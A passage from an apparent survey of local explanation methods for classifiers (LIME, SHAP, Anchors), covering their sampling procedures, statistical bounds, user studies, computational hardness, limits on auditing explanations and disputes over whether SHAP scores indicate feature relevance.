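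LIME first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a review or patches of similar pixels in a photograph. To make an altered copy, it randomly chooses how many parts to keep and which ones, then removes the rest. It runs the network on thousands of these copies and gives each one a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. To keep the explanation short, LIME selects a fixed number of parts with Lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to zero. It then fits a linear formula that uses only those parts, choosing the coefficients that minimise the weighted squared error.

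For the three-input neuron at A = 1, B = 1, C = 0, suppose "removing" a feature means flipping it. The neuron outputs 1 for exactly those copies that keep at least two of the three values. If all eight possible copies have equal weight, the best linear fit has an intercept of −1/4 and a coefficient of 1/2 for each feature kept. If each flip halves a copy's weight, the coefficients drop to 4/9. Both answers are equally correct, because they describe the neuron's behaviour over differently weighted neighbourhoods.

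The time an explanation takes depends almost entirely on how fast the model runs. On a 2016 laptop, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds to explain a prediction of a random forest (a classifier that averages many decision trees) using 5,000 copies, and about ten minutes to explain one prediction of a large image network.

### SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which scores features using the Shapley value from game theory. The Shapley value divides a payoff among the players who earned it together. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between the network's output for the input being explained and its average output.

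The calculation rests on a value function v(S). This is the expected output when the features in the set S have the explained input's values and the other features vary at random. With n features, the SHAP value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The first bracket is the share of all n! orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, a 2016 paper, therefore writes the Shapley value as feature i's average effect over all orderings.

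When all inputs are equally likely, the neuron's value function at A = 1, B = 1, C = 0 depends only on how many features are fixed.

| Features fixed | Expected output | Added by the last feature fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | – |
| Any one | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Any two | 1 | 1/4 |
| All three | 1 | 0 |

Each feature is equally likely to come first, second or third, so its SHAP value is (1/4 + 1/4 + 0)/3 = 1/6. The three values add up to 1/2, which is the output (1) minus the average output (1/2). At A = 1, B = 1, C = 1, the values are 1/3, 1/3 and −1/6, so C lowers the output on average.

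Lundberg and Lee proved that, for a given value function, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the scores add up to the output, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. LIME's usual coefficients don't have all three. The theorem is a good reason to choose Shapley values if one wants these properties, but it doesn't determine which value function to use.

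That choice can change the answer. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as a conditional expectation, in which the free features follow their distribution given the fixed ones. This is hard to estimate, so in practice they assume that features are independent and draw the free ones from their overall distribution. Suppose that A and B are always equal in the real data, with 0 and 1 equally likely, and that C is an independent coin flip. C then never affects the neuron's output on a real input. At A = 1, B = 1, C = 0, the conditional version gives C a score of 0. The independent version gives it 1/12, because it also runs the neuron on inputs where A and B differ. Both scores are correct, but the conditional one describes the neuron only on inputs that occur in practice.

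Software usually takes the values of the free features from a background dataset, which is often a small sample of the training data. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, point out that the background data helps define the score as well as estimate it. Two users with different background data are therefore estimating different Shapley values.

An exact calculation needs v(S) for all 2^n sets of features. KernelSHAP, the best-known estimator, samples some of these sets instead. For each one, it averages the network's output over the background rows to estimate v(S), and it then fits a linear formula with one coefficient per feature. The weight of a set with s features is

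(n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)],

where C(n, s) is the number of sets of that size. The empty set and the full set have infinite weight, which forces the formula to match the average output and the explained output exactly. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, a fit over all sets gives exactly the Shapley values. With 12 features, a set of one weighs 1/12 and a set of six only 1/3,024, so the very small and very large sets dominate. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows that drawing sets in proportion to their weights is equivalent to drawing them evenly and weighting the errors.

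KernelSHAP gives an estimate when it fits only a sample of the sets. In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) developed provable bounds on the exact values that can be used to check such estimates. KernelSHAP runs the model once for each combination of a set and a background row. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) used 1,500 sets and 40 rows, so each explanation required 60,000 runs of a random forest and took about 2.5 seconds.

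### Anchors

Anchors builds a rule from the feature values of the input being explained. It starts with an empty rule, which applies to every input, and forms candidates by adding one condition at a time. It must then identify the candidates with the highest precision while limiting how often it runs the network on unpromising ones.

Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who wants to find the best-paying slot machine in as few pulls as possible. Here each candidate rule is a machine, and a pull means drawing an input that matches the rule and running the network on it. The pull scores 1 if the output is the same as for the explained input and 0 otherwise. The KL-LUCB algorithm keeps a lower and an upper confidence limit on each rule's precision. At every step it samples two rules: the one with the best average so far and, among the others, the one with the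 highest upper limit. It stops once the second rule's upper limit is no more than a tolerance ε above the first rule's lower limit. Most draws therefore go to rules whose precision appears close to the best. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes an earlier version of the method, which made the same comparisons with Hoeffding's bound, derived below.

A rule counts as an anchor if P(precision ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ. The program draws inputs until it can accept the rule because the lower limit on its precision is above τ, or reject it because the upper limit is below τ. The full algorithm keeps the ten best rules at each length so that it can recover from an early mistake, and it returns the anchor with the highest coverage among those it finds. Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95, δ to 0.05 and ε to 0.1, and each explanation took between a few seconds and a few minutes.

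For the neuron at A = 1, B = 1, C = 0, the rules "A = 1", "B = 1" and "C = 0" each have a precision of 3/4, so none qualifies. Any two of these conditions together have a precision of 1 and a rule coverage of 1/4. With enough draws, Anchors will almost always return one of these pairs, chosen by chance. Here the pairs are the abductive explanations, but Anchors does not prove this. It would also have accepted a pair with a precision of 0.96.

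With τ at 0.95, a rule is acceptable even if up to 5% of the inputs it matches get a different output. With δ at 0.05, there is also up to a 5% chance that lucky samples lead the search to accept a rule whose precision is below 0.95. The published guarantee for KL-LUCB covers the choice of candidates in one round, but a search usually has several. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues later found, in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, that the precision Anchors reports was fairly accurate on some datasets and rather inaccurate on others.

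### Where the altered inputs come from

Every coefficient, score and precision is relative to the distribution of the altered inputs, and the explainers create these in quite different ways.

| Explainer and data | How it replaces the parts it changes |
|---|---|
| LIME, text | Deletes the words |
| LIME, images | Turns the patches grey |
| LIME, tables | Draws each feature separately, using statistics of the training data |
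| KernelSHAP, tables | Copies the values from a row of the background data |
| Anchors, text | Substitutes random words of the same part of speech, favouring similar ones |
| Anchors, images | Fills the patches with parts of another image |
| Anchors, tables | Copies the values from a row of a validation dataset |

Many of the generated samples look nothing like real data. Patel notes that if a table stores each occupation as a separate yes-or-no column, LIME can generate people with two occupations or none. Ribeiro and colleagues call their own images for Anchors "quite unrealistic", but they learned from them that the network still recognised a beagle that was underwater or had a human body.

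Even in tables, where Anchors copies whole rows, the altered inputs are hybrids of two people. This may be why precision sometimes falls short on real data. Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors for three classifiers on each of three datasets, and average precision on held-out people ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%. Two of the nine averages missed the 95% target, both on data about whether released prisoners were rearrested. The shortfalls were small, but the 95% guarantee applies only to the sampler's distribution, not to the held-out people.

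A dishonest owner can exploit the same gap by building a model that discriminates against real applicants but shows no bias on the unrealistic inputs that explainers generate. Patel cites work by Slack and colleagues showing that this method can conceal a model's bias from both LIME and SHAP.

### What a number of draws can promise

Suppose someone tests the rule "A = 1" on the neuron by drawing ten matching inputs at random. The rule fails for a quarter of the inputs it covers, so each draw gives an output of 1 with probability 3/4. The probability that all ten do, and the test finds no counterexample, is 0.75^10, or about 5.6%.

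More generally, if a rule fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent draws is (1 − p)^n. This drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n draws without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For ten draws, the exact upper limit is 25.9%, just above the neuron's true failure rate of 25%.

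When some draws fail, Hoeffding's bound applies. The observed proportion in n draws differs from the true one by ε or more with probability at most 2exp(−2nε²). Setting this probability to 5% gives n = ln(40)/(2ε²). Keeping the error below 0.1 with at least 95% confidence therefore takes 185 draws, and keeping it below 0.01 takes about 18,400, because each extra decimal place requires a hundred times as many draws.

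Neither formula depends on the number of features, because each draw counts only as a success or a failure, whether the input has three bits or 256 pixels. This is an advantage over exact methods, whose work can grow exponentially with the size of the input. A million draws without a failure limit the failure rate to about three in a million for any classifier. For an image classifier with 256 black-and-white pixels, however, up to about 3.5 × 10^71 images could still break the rule.

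Random sampling cannot prove that the failure rate is zero, because a small enough rate can go unnoticed in any finite number of draws. If inputs arrive at random from the sampled distribution, a rate below three in a million may be low enough. But an attacker who chooses the inputs needs only one counterexample, however unlikely the sampler is to draw it.

Both formulas also assume that the rule was fixed before the draws. An explainer that compares many rules and reports the best one is more likely to report a rule that looks good by chance. If someone tests "A = 1", "B = 1" and "C = 0" with ten separate draws each, the probability that at least one looks perfect is 16%, compared with 5.6% for a single rule. The standard correction divides the allowed 5% failure probability among the candidates. With 1,000 candidate rules, keeping the error to at most 0.01 for all of them takes about 53,000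 draws per rule instead of 18,400. The number of features matters indirectly here because more features mean more candidates, but the number of draws per rule grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

For a single fixed rule, sampling can be the better tool even when the weights are available. Narodytska and colleagues note that when every combination of feature values is allowed, a sampling algorithm can measure precision very efficiently to any tolerance. They used model counting because it also works when the inputs must satisfy extra conditions, such as being close to the explained input, where simple sampling may fail.

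Hoeffding's bound also applies to Shapley values estimated by drawing random orderings and random background inputs and averaging the change in the network's output when the feature is added. For a network that outputs 0 or 1, each change is −1, 0 or 1. This range is twice as wide as for a proportion, so the same error of 0.01 takes four times as many draws, or about 74,000 per feature. KernelSHAP's regression usually needs far fewer runs for similar accuracy, but the bound does not apply to it directly because its estimate is not a simple average.

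### Errors that more draws leave in place

LIME's formula can describe the network poorly no matter how many copies it uses. For the neuron at A = 1, B = 1, C = 0, the best linear fit over all eight copies predicts −0.25, 0.25, 0.75 and 1.25 for copies that keep zero, one, two and three values. The true outputs are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so every prediction is off by 0.25. Since the fit already uses every possible copy, the error comes entirely from fitting a straight line to a step.

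This error is harmless to someone who only wants to know the class, because rounding the predictions gives the right output for all eight copies. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg define local loss as the share of a region on which the simple classifier and the model disagree, so the explanation has a local loss of zero. The error is much worse for a small network that outputs 1 when its two inputs are equal. If all four input combinations have equal weight, LIME's best fit gives both features a coefficient of 0, although the output depends on both.

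Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a model may be too non-linear for any linear explanation to be faithful, and suggested showing users how well the formula fits. Patel measured the fit for a random forest that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. With 5,000 copies per explanation, LIME's formula typically accounted for 54.5% of the weighted variation in the forest's output, and for less than half in a fifth of the explanations. LIME's default setting, which groups numbers into ranges, raised the typical figure to about 62%. Fitting 12 coefficients to 5,000 copies leaves little room for sampling error, so most of the unexplained variation must be due to the formula being linear.

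KernelSHAP doesn't have this problem as an estimator, because it uses regression only to compute Shapley values. The problem does arise if someone uses the scores as a formula for other inputs. For the neuron, adding A's score of 1/6 to the average of 1/2 gives an expected output of 2/3 when only A is fixed, but the true value is 3/4. For the explained input itself, the average plus all the scores equals the model's output. Patel found that the two matched to about 16 decimal places, but this isn't evidence that the scores are accurate, because KernelSHAP forces the match.

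How a dataset encodes its features can also change the scores. Patel replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age range before passing it to the same forest. Depending on the ranges, this changed the predicted class for 0.8% to 5.8% of people. For 45% to 94% of people, the class stayed the same but KernelSHAP's score for age changed by more than it normally does between runs. The top three features usually stayed the same, so the problem mainly affects readers who compare the sizes of the scores.

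### Running the same explainer twice

A new random seed gives a new sample and so a slightly different explanation. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues expected LIME to be fairly robust to this, because distant copies carry little weight. Patel's results mostly support this. Across 120 people, the rankings of the 12 features from two runs of LIME had a typical correlation of 0.944, where 1 means the same order. For KernelSHAP, the correlation was 0.997. Each explainer typically kept the same top three features between runs. Age's share of all scores varied about five times as much between runs of LIME as between runs of KernelSHAP.

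Hwang and colleagues found much less stability in SHAP. They ran KernelSHAP five times on the same neural network and the same inputs, with 100 new background rows each time. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top feature differed in 42.9% of the pairs of runs, but on two smaller datasets, one on credit and one on diabetes, it stayed the same in 96–97% of runs. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) likewise reports almost identical SHAP scores in every run on two datasets.

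The background rows probably explain much of the difference between Patel's result and the 42.9%. Patel seems to have kept the same 40 rows and varied only the sampled sets of features. KernelSHAP could use up to 1,024 sets, which is as many as the ten features in Give Me Some Credit can form, so most of the variation on that dataset must have come from something other than the choice of sets. The new background rows are the obvious candidate.

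Sampling error affects rankings more when features have nearly equal SHAP values. The neuron's three features all have a SHAP value of exactly 1/6 at A = 1, B = 1, C = 0, so even a tiny sampling error decides which one a program lists first. This also explains why Hwang and colleagues found almost no instability when they measured the numerical distance between explanations, but a lot when they compared rankings. The ranking matters to a person who has been refused a loan. In one of their examples, the first run attributed the refusal to the credit amount, existing credit lines and the loan's duration, while the second attributed it to savings, the checking account and credit history. The network was highly confident in the refusal both times.

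A stable explanation can still be wrong. Summarising the background data with a few cluster centres made SHAP's results much more repeatable, but moved them further from the results for the full training data. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, Hwang and colleagues found that the top three features differed substantially from the full-data result in 89% of comparisons when they used cluster centres, and in 6% when they used randomly chosen rows. They recommend reporting the spread over several runs, which is sensible but multiplies the computing time. A single run over the 9,000 test cases in this dataset took about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

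### What people did with the explanations

The first user studies tested whether explanations help people, and compared the new methods with older ones or with no explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. No control group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so some of the change may have come from the second look.

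In another experiment, online workers without machine learning training read LIME's explanations of a text classifier and marked words that the classifier should ignore. Removing these words made the classifier more accurate on new websites, and the work took about 11 minutes over three rounds. An explanation can help find this kind of flaw without being exact, as long as it points a person towards something suspicious that they can then check.

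Lundberg and Lee tested whether people divide credit as Shapley values do. In one story, three men earned a joint profit equal to the highest of their individual scores, which were 5, 4 and 0. Shapley values give them 3, 2 and 0. The 52 online participants who read this story, and 30 others who read one about symptoms, gave answers closer to SHAP than to the alternatives. This suggests that Shapley values match intuitions about fair credit, at least in very simple cases, but it doesn't show that they help anyone understand a network.

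The Anchors study came closest to testing understanding. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students to predict what a model would do with new inputs, and to answer "I don't know" unless they were very confident. The table shows the percentage of predictions that were correct after students saw one explanation and, in brackets, the percentage of inputs for which they made a prediction.

| Task | No explanation | LIME | Anchors |
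|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54.8 (79.6) | 68.3 (89.2) | 100.0 (43.1) |
| Rearrest | 83.1 (63.5) | 98.1 (55.4) | 97.8 (24.6) |
| Questions about image 1 | 61.5 (39.8) | 57.5 (71.5) | 93.0 (31.9) |
| Questions about image 2 | 68.4 (30.8) | 76.3 (54.2) | 98.9 (27.3) |

Students with anchors were rarely wrong, but they answered far less often. On the income task, LIME users predicted roughly 61% of all inputs correctly and about 28% incorrectly, while Anchors users predicted about 43% correctly and none incorrectly. Anchors is clearly better when avoiding wrong guesses matters most, but its advantage is less clear otherwise. Its lead in accuracy on that task also disappeared after a second explanation, when LIME users reached 89.9% and Anchors users 87.4%. Students worked faster with anchors on every task, taking 13 seconds per income prediction after one explanation, compared with 28.5 seconds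 with LIME.

Later results are less encouraging. In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Explainability for Multivariate Time Series* (2021), participants found LIME's explanation helpful in 86 of 200 cases and SHAP's in 82. Without an explanation, they felt they understood the prediction in only seven. Explanations were much more helpful than having none, but most of them didn't help. The study also recorded participants' impressions instead of testing what they could predict.

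None of these studies included abductive explanations or any others that come with a proof, and user studies that do are hard to find. People may not find proven explanations more useful. The minimal explanations that Ignatiev and colleagues computed for images fixed nearly two thirds of the pixels, and a person may learn less from a list that long than from three words with no guarantee.

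## What theory proves about costs and limits

Some of the computation a proof requires is inherent in the task, so better software cannot remove it. Complexity theory sorts tasks into classes by how much computation they require. The easiest class, P, contains the yes-or-no questions that a program can always answer in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. This section also uses four harder classes.

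| Class | What it contains | Typical question about a logical formula |
|---|---|---|
| NP | Questions for which a program can quickly check a proposed proof of "yes" | Does any assignment satisfy it? |
| coNP | Questions for which a program can quickly check a proposed proof of "no" | Does every assignment satisfy it? |
| PP | Questions about whether most cases have a property | Do most assignments satisfy it? |
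| #P | Counting problems | How many assignments satisfy it? |

A problem is hard for a class if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. It is complete if it also belongs to the class.

### How hard each task is

Shi and colleagues proved that checking one input's robustness is coNP-complete. It belongs to coNP because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. To show that it is hard, they start from a formula that joins several AND-conditions with OR. Deciding whether such a formula is true for all assignments of its n variables is a standard coNP-complete problem. They add a new input variable that forces the output to 1 when set to 1. From any starting point where this variable is 0, no number of flips changes the output if the formula is always true, and n or fewer flips are enough if it isn't. A robustness checker would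 therefore also decide whether the formula is always true. Such a formula is already a two-layer binarized network, with one neuron for each AND and one for the OR, so even shallow networks can be hard to verify.

For a single neuron, robustness is easy to compute by flipping inputs in order of how far each moves the weighted sum. But compiling a neuron into a decision diagram is NP-hard. Consider a neuron with weights 9, 14, 23, 31 and 1 and a threshold of 46. The last input can affect the output only if some of the other four weights add up to exactly 45, as 14 and 31 do. With many large weights, deciding whether such a subset exists is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. A reduced OBDD shows the answer immediately, because it tests the last input only if that input can affect the output. A compiler that was fast on every neuron would therefore also solve subset-sum quickly.

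This argument needs weights with many digits, so it doesn't apply to a strict BNN, where the difficulty comes entirely from combining the neurons.

Computing average robustness is PP-hard, which Shi and colleagues proved for the part of the average that comes from inputs with output 1. They take a formula with n variables and add a variable that must be 1 for the output to be 1. Flipping this variable changes any output of 1 to 0, so every input with output 1 has a robustness of 1. These inputs therefore contribute the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2^(n+1), so computing their contribution would also give the number of satisfying assignments.

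Computing exact SHAP scores for neural networks is #P-hard, according to a 2022 proof by Van den Broeck and others that Boetius and colleagues cite. This means it is at least as hard as every counting problem in the class #P. SHAP scores add up to the output minus the average output, so when all inputs are equally likely and the output is 0 or 1, they can be used to count the inputs with an output of 1. For the three-input neuron at A = 1, B = 1, C = 0, the three scores of 1/6 add up to 1/2. The output is 1, so the average over all eight inputs is 1/2, and four inputs have an output of 1.

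This argument doesn't apply when the background dataset is small, because a few runs of the network then give the average output. But exact SHAP can still be hard. Suppose the background is a single row of zeros, the explained input is all ones, and the network is one neuron with positive weights. A set of features then produces an output of 1 if its weights add up to at least the threshold, much as a coalition wins in a council where members have different numbers of votes. Létoffé and colleagues note that computing Shapley values for such weighted voting is #P-complete, although small whole-number weights again make it much easier.

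Exact scores are also quick to compute once someone has compiled the network into a small diagram, though the compilation is then the hard part. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, cites a polynomial-time algorithm for certain Boolean circuits, including OBDDs and SDDs.

### Why one solver query usually scales further than a count

NP and coNP both lie inside PP, so a fast method for majority questions would also answer every solver question, but nobody knows how to turn a fast method for solver questions into one for majority questions. Shi and colleagues say this is why solver-based methods scale further than counting and compilation. A solver can also stop at the first counterexample, while a counter must account for all of them. Checking an abductive explanation is also a solver question.

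These complexity classes describe worst cases, so they show which problems tend to be harder, not how long a given network will take. Counting may be quick on a small network, while a single robustness query may never finish on a large one.

Boetius and colleagues use this for SHAP. To score one feature, they group the sets of other features by which features a set must include or leave out. If a group fixes whether each of s features is included, and includes r of them, its sets have a combined Shapley weight of 1/[(s + 1) × C(s, r)], where C(s, r) is the number of ways to choose r features from s. Their program uses bound propagation to calculate limits on how much the scored feature can add in each group, multiplies these limits by the weights and sums them. It then splits groups until the bounds on the score are tight enough. For a linear model, the first group gives the exact score,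 but in the worst case the program has to split down to single sets.

All these hardness results are proved by reduction and need no unproved assumption. Concluding that no polynomial-time algorithm exists does require one, and P ≠ NP is enough. None of the results uses the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger claim that a basic form of the SAT problem needs exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted that hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, described in Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). P ≠ NP by itself rules out only polynomial time, so with the hypothesis refuted, the best possible worst-case running time could be well below exponential while still being more than polynomial. Particular algorithms, such as branch and bound, can still take exponential time.

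### What queries alone cannot prove

An explainer that only queries the network avoids the computation needed to analyse its weights, but it can't prove a claim about a large set of inputs, no matter how well designed it is or how fast the computer is.

A method that only queries a network with n binary inputs must try all 2^n possible inputs to certify that the network always outputs 1. Suppose it stops earlier on a network for which this is true and reports that the claim holds. A second network could output 0 on one input the method didn't try and 1 everywhere else. The method would make the same queries, get the same outputs and report the same conclusion, which would now be false. Choosing queries at random hardly helps. With 256 black-and-white pixels, a trillion random queries would find the exception with a probability of about 10^−65.

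The second network can be a single neuron in the strict form that outputs 1 whenever at least one of its n literals holds. This condition fails for exactly one input. Knowing that the network is small would therefore not help, but someone who can read the weights finds the exception immediately.

The same argument applies to explanations. To certify by queries a rule that fixes k of n binary features, a method must try all 2^(n−k) matching inputs. The short rules people want therefore take the most queries to certify. A rule that fixes 246 of 256 binary pixels takes 1,024 queries, while one that fixes three takes about 10^76.

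Reliable knowledge about the model can replace most of the queries. For example, if raising a feature never lowers the output, a tester can check whether a set of fixed feature values guarantees an output of 1 with a single query, by setting every other feature to its lowest value. But someone must first establish that the model has this property, and queries alone can't do that.

### Auditing a company's explanations

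Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg asked how well outsiders could check explanations with even less access. In their setup, a company uses a model to make decisions and explains each one, and an auditor checks whether the explanations fit the decisions. The auditor might be a group of job applicants who pool the letters they received. Each explanation is a region around the input and a simple classifier that is supposed to match the model there. The auditor sees n random cases with their decisions and explanations, but can't run the model on new inputs.

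An explanation counts as bad if its simple classifier disagrees with the model on at least a share γ of its region. The auditor must estimate the share of cases with bad explanations to within ε₂. The cutoff γ can be off by a factor between 1 − ε₁ and 1 + ε₁. The locality, λ, is the probability of the smallest region in any explanation.

The main theorem gives a number of cases that is not enough. For every auditor there is a model and an explainer with locality λ for which the estimate is outside the allowed range with probability at least 1/3 whenever

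n ≤ c₀ / [ε × λ^(1 − c₁ε)],

where ε is the larger tolerance and c₀ and c₁ are constants. The theorem assumes that both tolerances are below 1/48, γ is below 1/3 and λ is below ε₂². It also assumes that each point has at least one feature whose exact value has probability zero, as is usual for a continuous measurement such as body weight. The population can otherwise be quite ordinary, and the explanations can be as simple as Anchors rules. The result needs no assumption from complexity theory, because the auditor lacks information and not computing time.

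An auditor learns about a region only from cases that fall inside it. If a region has a probability of one in a million, a million letters will contain about one such case. Combining weak evidence from many regions doesn't solve this, because the proof uses models for which an auditor learns nothing from a few cases in the same region. The share of bad explanations is about 1/2 for some of these models and about 1/2 + 4ε₂ for others, so no single estimate is close enough to both.

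Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also describe an auditor that always succeeds with about 1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²) cases, ignoring logarithmic factors. Both bounds grow roughly in proportion to 1/λ, so small regions are the obstacle. The number of cases needed is much less certain. If λ is one in a million, γ is 0.1 and both tolerances are 0.01, the lower bound proves only that up to about 130 cases are too few, while the successful auditor needs about 10^12. With λ at 10^−12, the lower bound rises to about 42 million.

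Regions can easily be that small when there are many features. In one example, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model puts the middle sphere in one class and the inner and outer spheres in the other. Any linear explanation for a ball around a point on the outer sphere either disagrees with the model on at least a sixth of that region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that limit is less than a billionth of the data.

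The theorem is consistent with the sampling bounds in the previous section, because those apply to someone who can draw inputs from the region and run the model on them. It is therefore a strong argument for giving auditors access to the model, but a weaker one against local explanations themselves. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also recommend giving auditors access, and they expect Anchors to remain auditable on tables with few features.

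### Classifiers for which SHAP and logic disagree

Researchers also dispute whether SHAP scores are useful even when they are exact. In logic-based explanation, a feature is relevant to a decision if it appears in at least one abductive explanation of that decision. Researchers in this field have constructed classifiers for which SHAP gives an irrelevant feature a nonzero score and a relevant feature a score of zero.

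Marques-Silva gives an example with four binary features. The classifier outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and also for the inputs 0111 and 1010. It outputs 0 for the other ten inputs. The task is to explain why it outputs 0 for the input 0011.

This decision has two abductive explanations. The values x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0 guarantee an output of 0, and so do x₂ = 0 and x₄ = 1. Neither explanation includes x₃, so it is irrelevant. The table shows how much the expected output changes when x₃ or x₄ is fixed at its actual value, depending on how many other features are already fixed and assuming all 16 inputs are equally likely.

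| Features already fixed | Weight of each set | Changes from fixing x₃ | Changes from fixing x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | +1/8 | 0 |
| One | 1/12 | +1/8, +1/8, +1/8 | +1/8, −1/8, 0 |
| Two | 1/12 | 0, +1/4, 0 | 0, +1/4, −1/4 |
| Three | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| SHAP score | | 1/12 | 0 |

The relevant feature x₄ scores 0 because its effects cancel. Fixing it lowers the expected output when x₂ is already fixed and raises it by the same amount when x₁ is already fixed. The irrelevant feature x₃ scores 1/12, partly because x₃ = 1 in four of the six inputs with an output of 1. x₁ scores −1/8 and x₂ scores −1/3, so SHAP does at least rank x₂, the only feature in both explanations, first by magnitude.

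In a second example, an irrelevant feature gets the largest score in absolute value. The classifier outputs 1 when x₄ = 1 and exactly two of the other three features are 1. For the input 1111 it outputs 0, and the only abductive explanation is that the first three features are all 1, since the output is then 0 whatever the value of x₄. Yet x₄ scores 11/64, while each of the others scores −23/192. The score for x₄ makes sense as an average, because the output is never 1 unless x₄ = 1.

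Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, show that this also happens with features that take more than two values and with more than two classes. Létoffé and colleagues describe a continuous model with two numeric features and a constant α. At the explained input, the first feature alone guarantees the output. Its effects cancel as in their two-feature example in the first section, so it scores 0, while the irrelevant second feature scores α. Since α can be any number except 0, the irrelevant feature's score can be arbitrarily large.

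*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) concludes from such examples that Shapley values for explainability are "fundamentally flawed". It suggests the flaw comes from averaging over every set of features, including some that should not count.

### Average contribution or logical relevance

Huang and Marques-Silva prove that the smallest changes that alter a decision never involve an irrelevant feature. For the input 0011, changing x₂ alone, or x₁ and x₄ together, alters the decision. So a person who wants a different decision has no use for x₃, which has a positive Shapley value, and may need x₄, which has a Shapley value of 0. They use this proof to answer the objection that a Shapley value measures a feature's average contribution and was never meant to show logical relevance.

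That is a good reason not to use SHAP for advice on how to change a decision. But it isn't independent evidence that the scores are wrong, because Huang and Marques-Silva also prove that the features in these smallest changes are exactly the relevant ones. Létoffé and colleagues likewise call scores misleading when a score of 0 doesn't coincide with irrelevance. The examples are misleading by that definition, but a defender of SHAP would reject it.

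Few published defences take this line. The closest is by Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), who argue in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* that SHAP values are statistics that summarise a function, much as a mean summarises a dataset. In their view, anyone who takes a score of 0 to mean "irrelevant" is misreading the statistic, as people often misread p-values. But they hardly defend SHAP. They point out that attribution methods differ widely on which features are important, so it is unclear which everyday question any of them answers. It is clearer which questions anchors and counterfactual explanations answer.

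*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also treats attribution narrowly, as dividing one prediction into contributions from each feature, and separates it from explanation in general and from cause and effect. Another defence appeals to SHAP's record. He and Shaposhnik (2025), quoted by Létoffé and colleagues, wrote that SHAP had contributed to significant discoveries in science, engineering and business. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity can't establish rigour and that the main conclusions of such studies should be re-examined. A successful discovery does show that the scores were useful in that case, but it doesn't show that a feature could safely be ignored because its score was 0.

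Zero scores do justify ignoring a feature if they occur at enough inputs. For the common version of SHAP that draws the free features independently of the fixed ones, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) proved in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* that a function doesn't depend on a feature exactly when the feature's SHAP value is 0 at every point of the extended support. The extended support contains all combinations of values that the features take separately. In Marques-Silva's first example, x₄ scores 0 at 0011 but 5/24 at 0111, so checking all inputs would reveal that it matters.

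A function can clearly depend on a feature whose SHAP value is 0 on every realistic input. Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed such a function for data that form a ring, choosing its values outside the ring so that the effects cancel at every point on it. Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before computing SHAP values. A small average absolute value then means that dropping the feature has little effect. They proved that this also holds for KernelSHAP, even when its estimates are not close to the true Shapley values.

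The general results are worse for explaining a single decision. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods with two properties: their scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, and their scores for a sum of two models are the sums of the separate scores. SHAP has both properties. The paper proves that for fairly rich classes of models, including neural networks, such methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. A user with a specific question can do better by running the model repeatedly to answer it directly.

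The scores in the table are calculated from all 16 inputs, so none of this depends on sampling error. *The Explanation Game* (2025) distinguishes these theoretical SHAP scores from the software's estimates. The examples prove that, under SHAP's usual definition, a score can't be used to determine whether a feature is relevant to a decision. They don't measure how accurate KernelSHAP is, and a handful of constructed classifiers can't show how often the conflict arises in practice.

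Changing the value function removes the conflict. Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley formula but give a set of features the value 1 if it guarantees the output and 0 if it doesn't. For the input 0011, the scores of the four features become 1/6, 2/3, 0 and 1/6, so only the irrelevant feature gets 0. Computing each value now requires proving whether the set guarantees the output, which is a coNP problem. For complex models, their tool nuSHAP therefore checks this only on a sample or on the training data, so the guarantee doesn't cover other inputs.

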